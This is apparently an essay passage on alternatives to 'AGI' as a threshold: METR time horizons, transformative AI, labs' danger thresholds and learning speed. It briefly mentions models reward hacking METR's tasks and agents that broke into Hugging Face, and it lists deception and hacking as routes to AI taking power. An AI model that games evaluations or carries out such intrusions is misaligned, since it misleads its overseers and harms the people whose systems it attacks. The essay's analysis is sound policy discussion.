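If success falls smoothly with length, the 50 per cent horizon on this work is a little over two hours, about a twentieth of a working week. Success also varied widely by type of job. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring a model's training but only 25 per cent of those writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, the agents have improved more than these figures show.

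In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasters should rely on records like these. At 80 per cent success, Faisal reports finding horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam is right that employers should not assume METR's horizons will hold in their own offices. But METR gives every model the same tasks, so its measure is better for comparing models.

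Judgement is harder to test. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the organisation expects of employees.

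### Transformative AI

Another approach is to measure AI's consequences instead of its abilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, and a machine that matched people at everything might be too expensive to use widely enough to have that effect.

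Transformative AI is defined by the change it causes, so something important is certain to change at this threshold. But nobody can confirm that AI has reached it until the change is well under way. The term "industrial revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s, about a century after the revolution began. A government that waited for that kind of proof would start preparing far too late.

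Forecasters who care about transformation need an ability they can watch for before it happens. Karnofsky suggested PASTA, a process for automating scientific and technological advancement. A commenter on *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, an essay that recommends avoiding the term, proposed PASTA as a better target. The reply was that this bar might be too high, which is a fair worry if AI can do great harm or good long before it automates all of science.

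### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies already use thresholds that don't refer to human-level ability. Their safety frameworks list dangers, set a level of ability for each, and require extra safeguards when a model reaches it. Morris and colleagues describe the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, in which the company adapted the safety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

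OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests. Neither safeguard depended on Brockman's view that AGI had arrived.

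Anthropic treats help with known chemical and biological weapons separately from help with new ones, and calls its threshold for new ones CB-2. In June 2026 it said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. A specialised biology program could be this dangerous without being able to hold a conversation, so these thresholds don't require generality either.

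These thresholds are more useful than AGI for making decisions, because each is tied to a response. But the company that wants to sell a model is usually the one that judges whether it has crossed a threshold, and outsiders may disagree. After METR's study of Anthropic in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research looked as though it "has already been crossed", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports.

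### Speed of adaptation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, LeCun and his co-authors would replace the goal of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as the ability to learn to surpass people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. Nobody can test every skill, but an examiner can time how long a system takes to learn a few new tasks.

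They also object to using human performance as a baseline, because programs that improve by practicing against themselves can surpass people without imitating them. They expect specialists to do better than generalists, so they see no reason for the same AI to both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

A measure of learning speed would help an employer predict how soon a machine could take over a new job, which a fixed test predicts badly. But the definition still compares machines with people, since it requires a system to be able to surpass us at every human task. That is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set.

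Speed also means little without a target. Imagine two systems learning to process insurance claims:

| | Hours to reach a clerk's standard | Hours to reach an expert's standard |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 1,000 |
| System B | 50 | 200 |

System A learns faster if the employer wants a clerk, but System B does if she wants an expert. The comparison also depends on which tasks are chosen, and LeCun and his co-authors do not say what makes a task useful enough to include.

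### A separate threshold for each concern

Some writers on AI risk would stop looking for one replacement and ask a separate question about each thing people worry about:

| Concern | What to watch | Why human level may be unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Faster research | How much AI shortens the time to a result | Trying many ideas can make up for poor judgement about which to try |
| Taking power from people | Hacking, deception and carrying out long plans | None of these requires emotion or a sense of humour |
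| Pursuing its own goals | Whether an aim persists from one task to the next | Engineers can add memory with ordinary software |
| Economic change | The cost and share of work that machines do | Automating part of the work can still be disruptive |
| Moral standing | Evidence that the machine can suffer | Animals can suffer without human abilities |

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess even though its judgement was probably worse than his. So anyone who thinks AI can't be dangerous because it lacks some human ability should check whether the danger depends on that ability.

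Researchers can add to the list as they learn more. The economic row could sensibly include the level of coordination at which a larger team of machines always produces more per worker. Separate thresholds would also stop a company from treating success on one question as an answer to the others.

### The case for keeping one threshold

A busy minister will understand "as capable as a person" more easily than a list of five thresholds. Even a single number can confuse people. Newsroom America reports MIT Technology Review's view that METR's chart is easy to misread because its measures are complicated. A two-hour horizon on the chart means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. A reader could easily think it means that the model can work alone for two hours, but the model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

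People and AI models can also game the measures that would replace a single threshold. METR's staff have to check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. A developer could train a model on tasks like METR's, or a company could interpret its own safety thresholds generously. Morris and colleagues favour including dangerous abilities in tests of AGI, but warn that malicious people could use public tests to improve their own systems.

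Some of the replacements still measure machines against people. Morris and colleagues grade machines by human percentiles, and METR grades tasks by how long they take people. METR's scale works best for tasks that are hard for people and machines for the same reasons. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand takes a person an hour or more, but a computer does it instantly. People also need only seconds to spot the surrounded groups that the Go program KataGo misses.

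Separate thresholds for each danger may miss abilities that are dangerous only together. Suppose an attack has three stages, hacking, persuasion and planning, and a company adds safeguards when a model succeeds at any one of them more than 80 per cent of the time:

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Planning | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 34% |

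The company would add safeguards to Model A and release Model B without them, even though Model B is 38 times as likely to complete the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face combined hacking with coordination, which a test of one agent working alone could have missed.

Companies can reduce this problem by testing whole attacks as well as separate abilities, but they have to think of the attack first. Even a crude measure of general ability gives some warning of dangers that nobody has listed.
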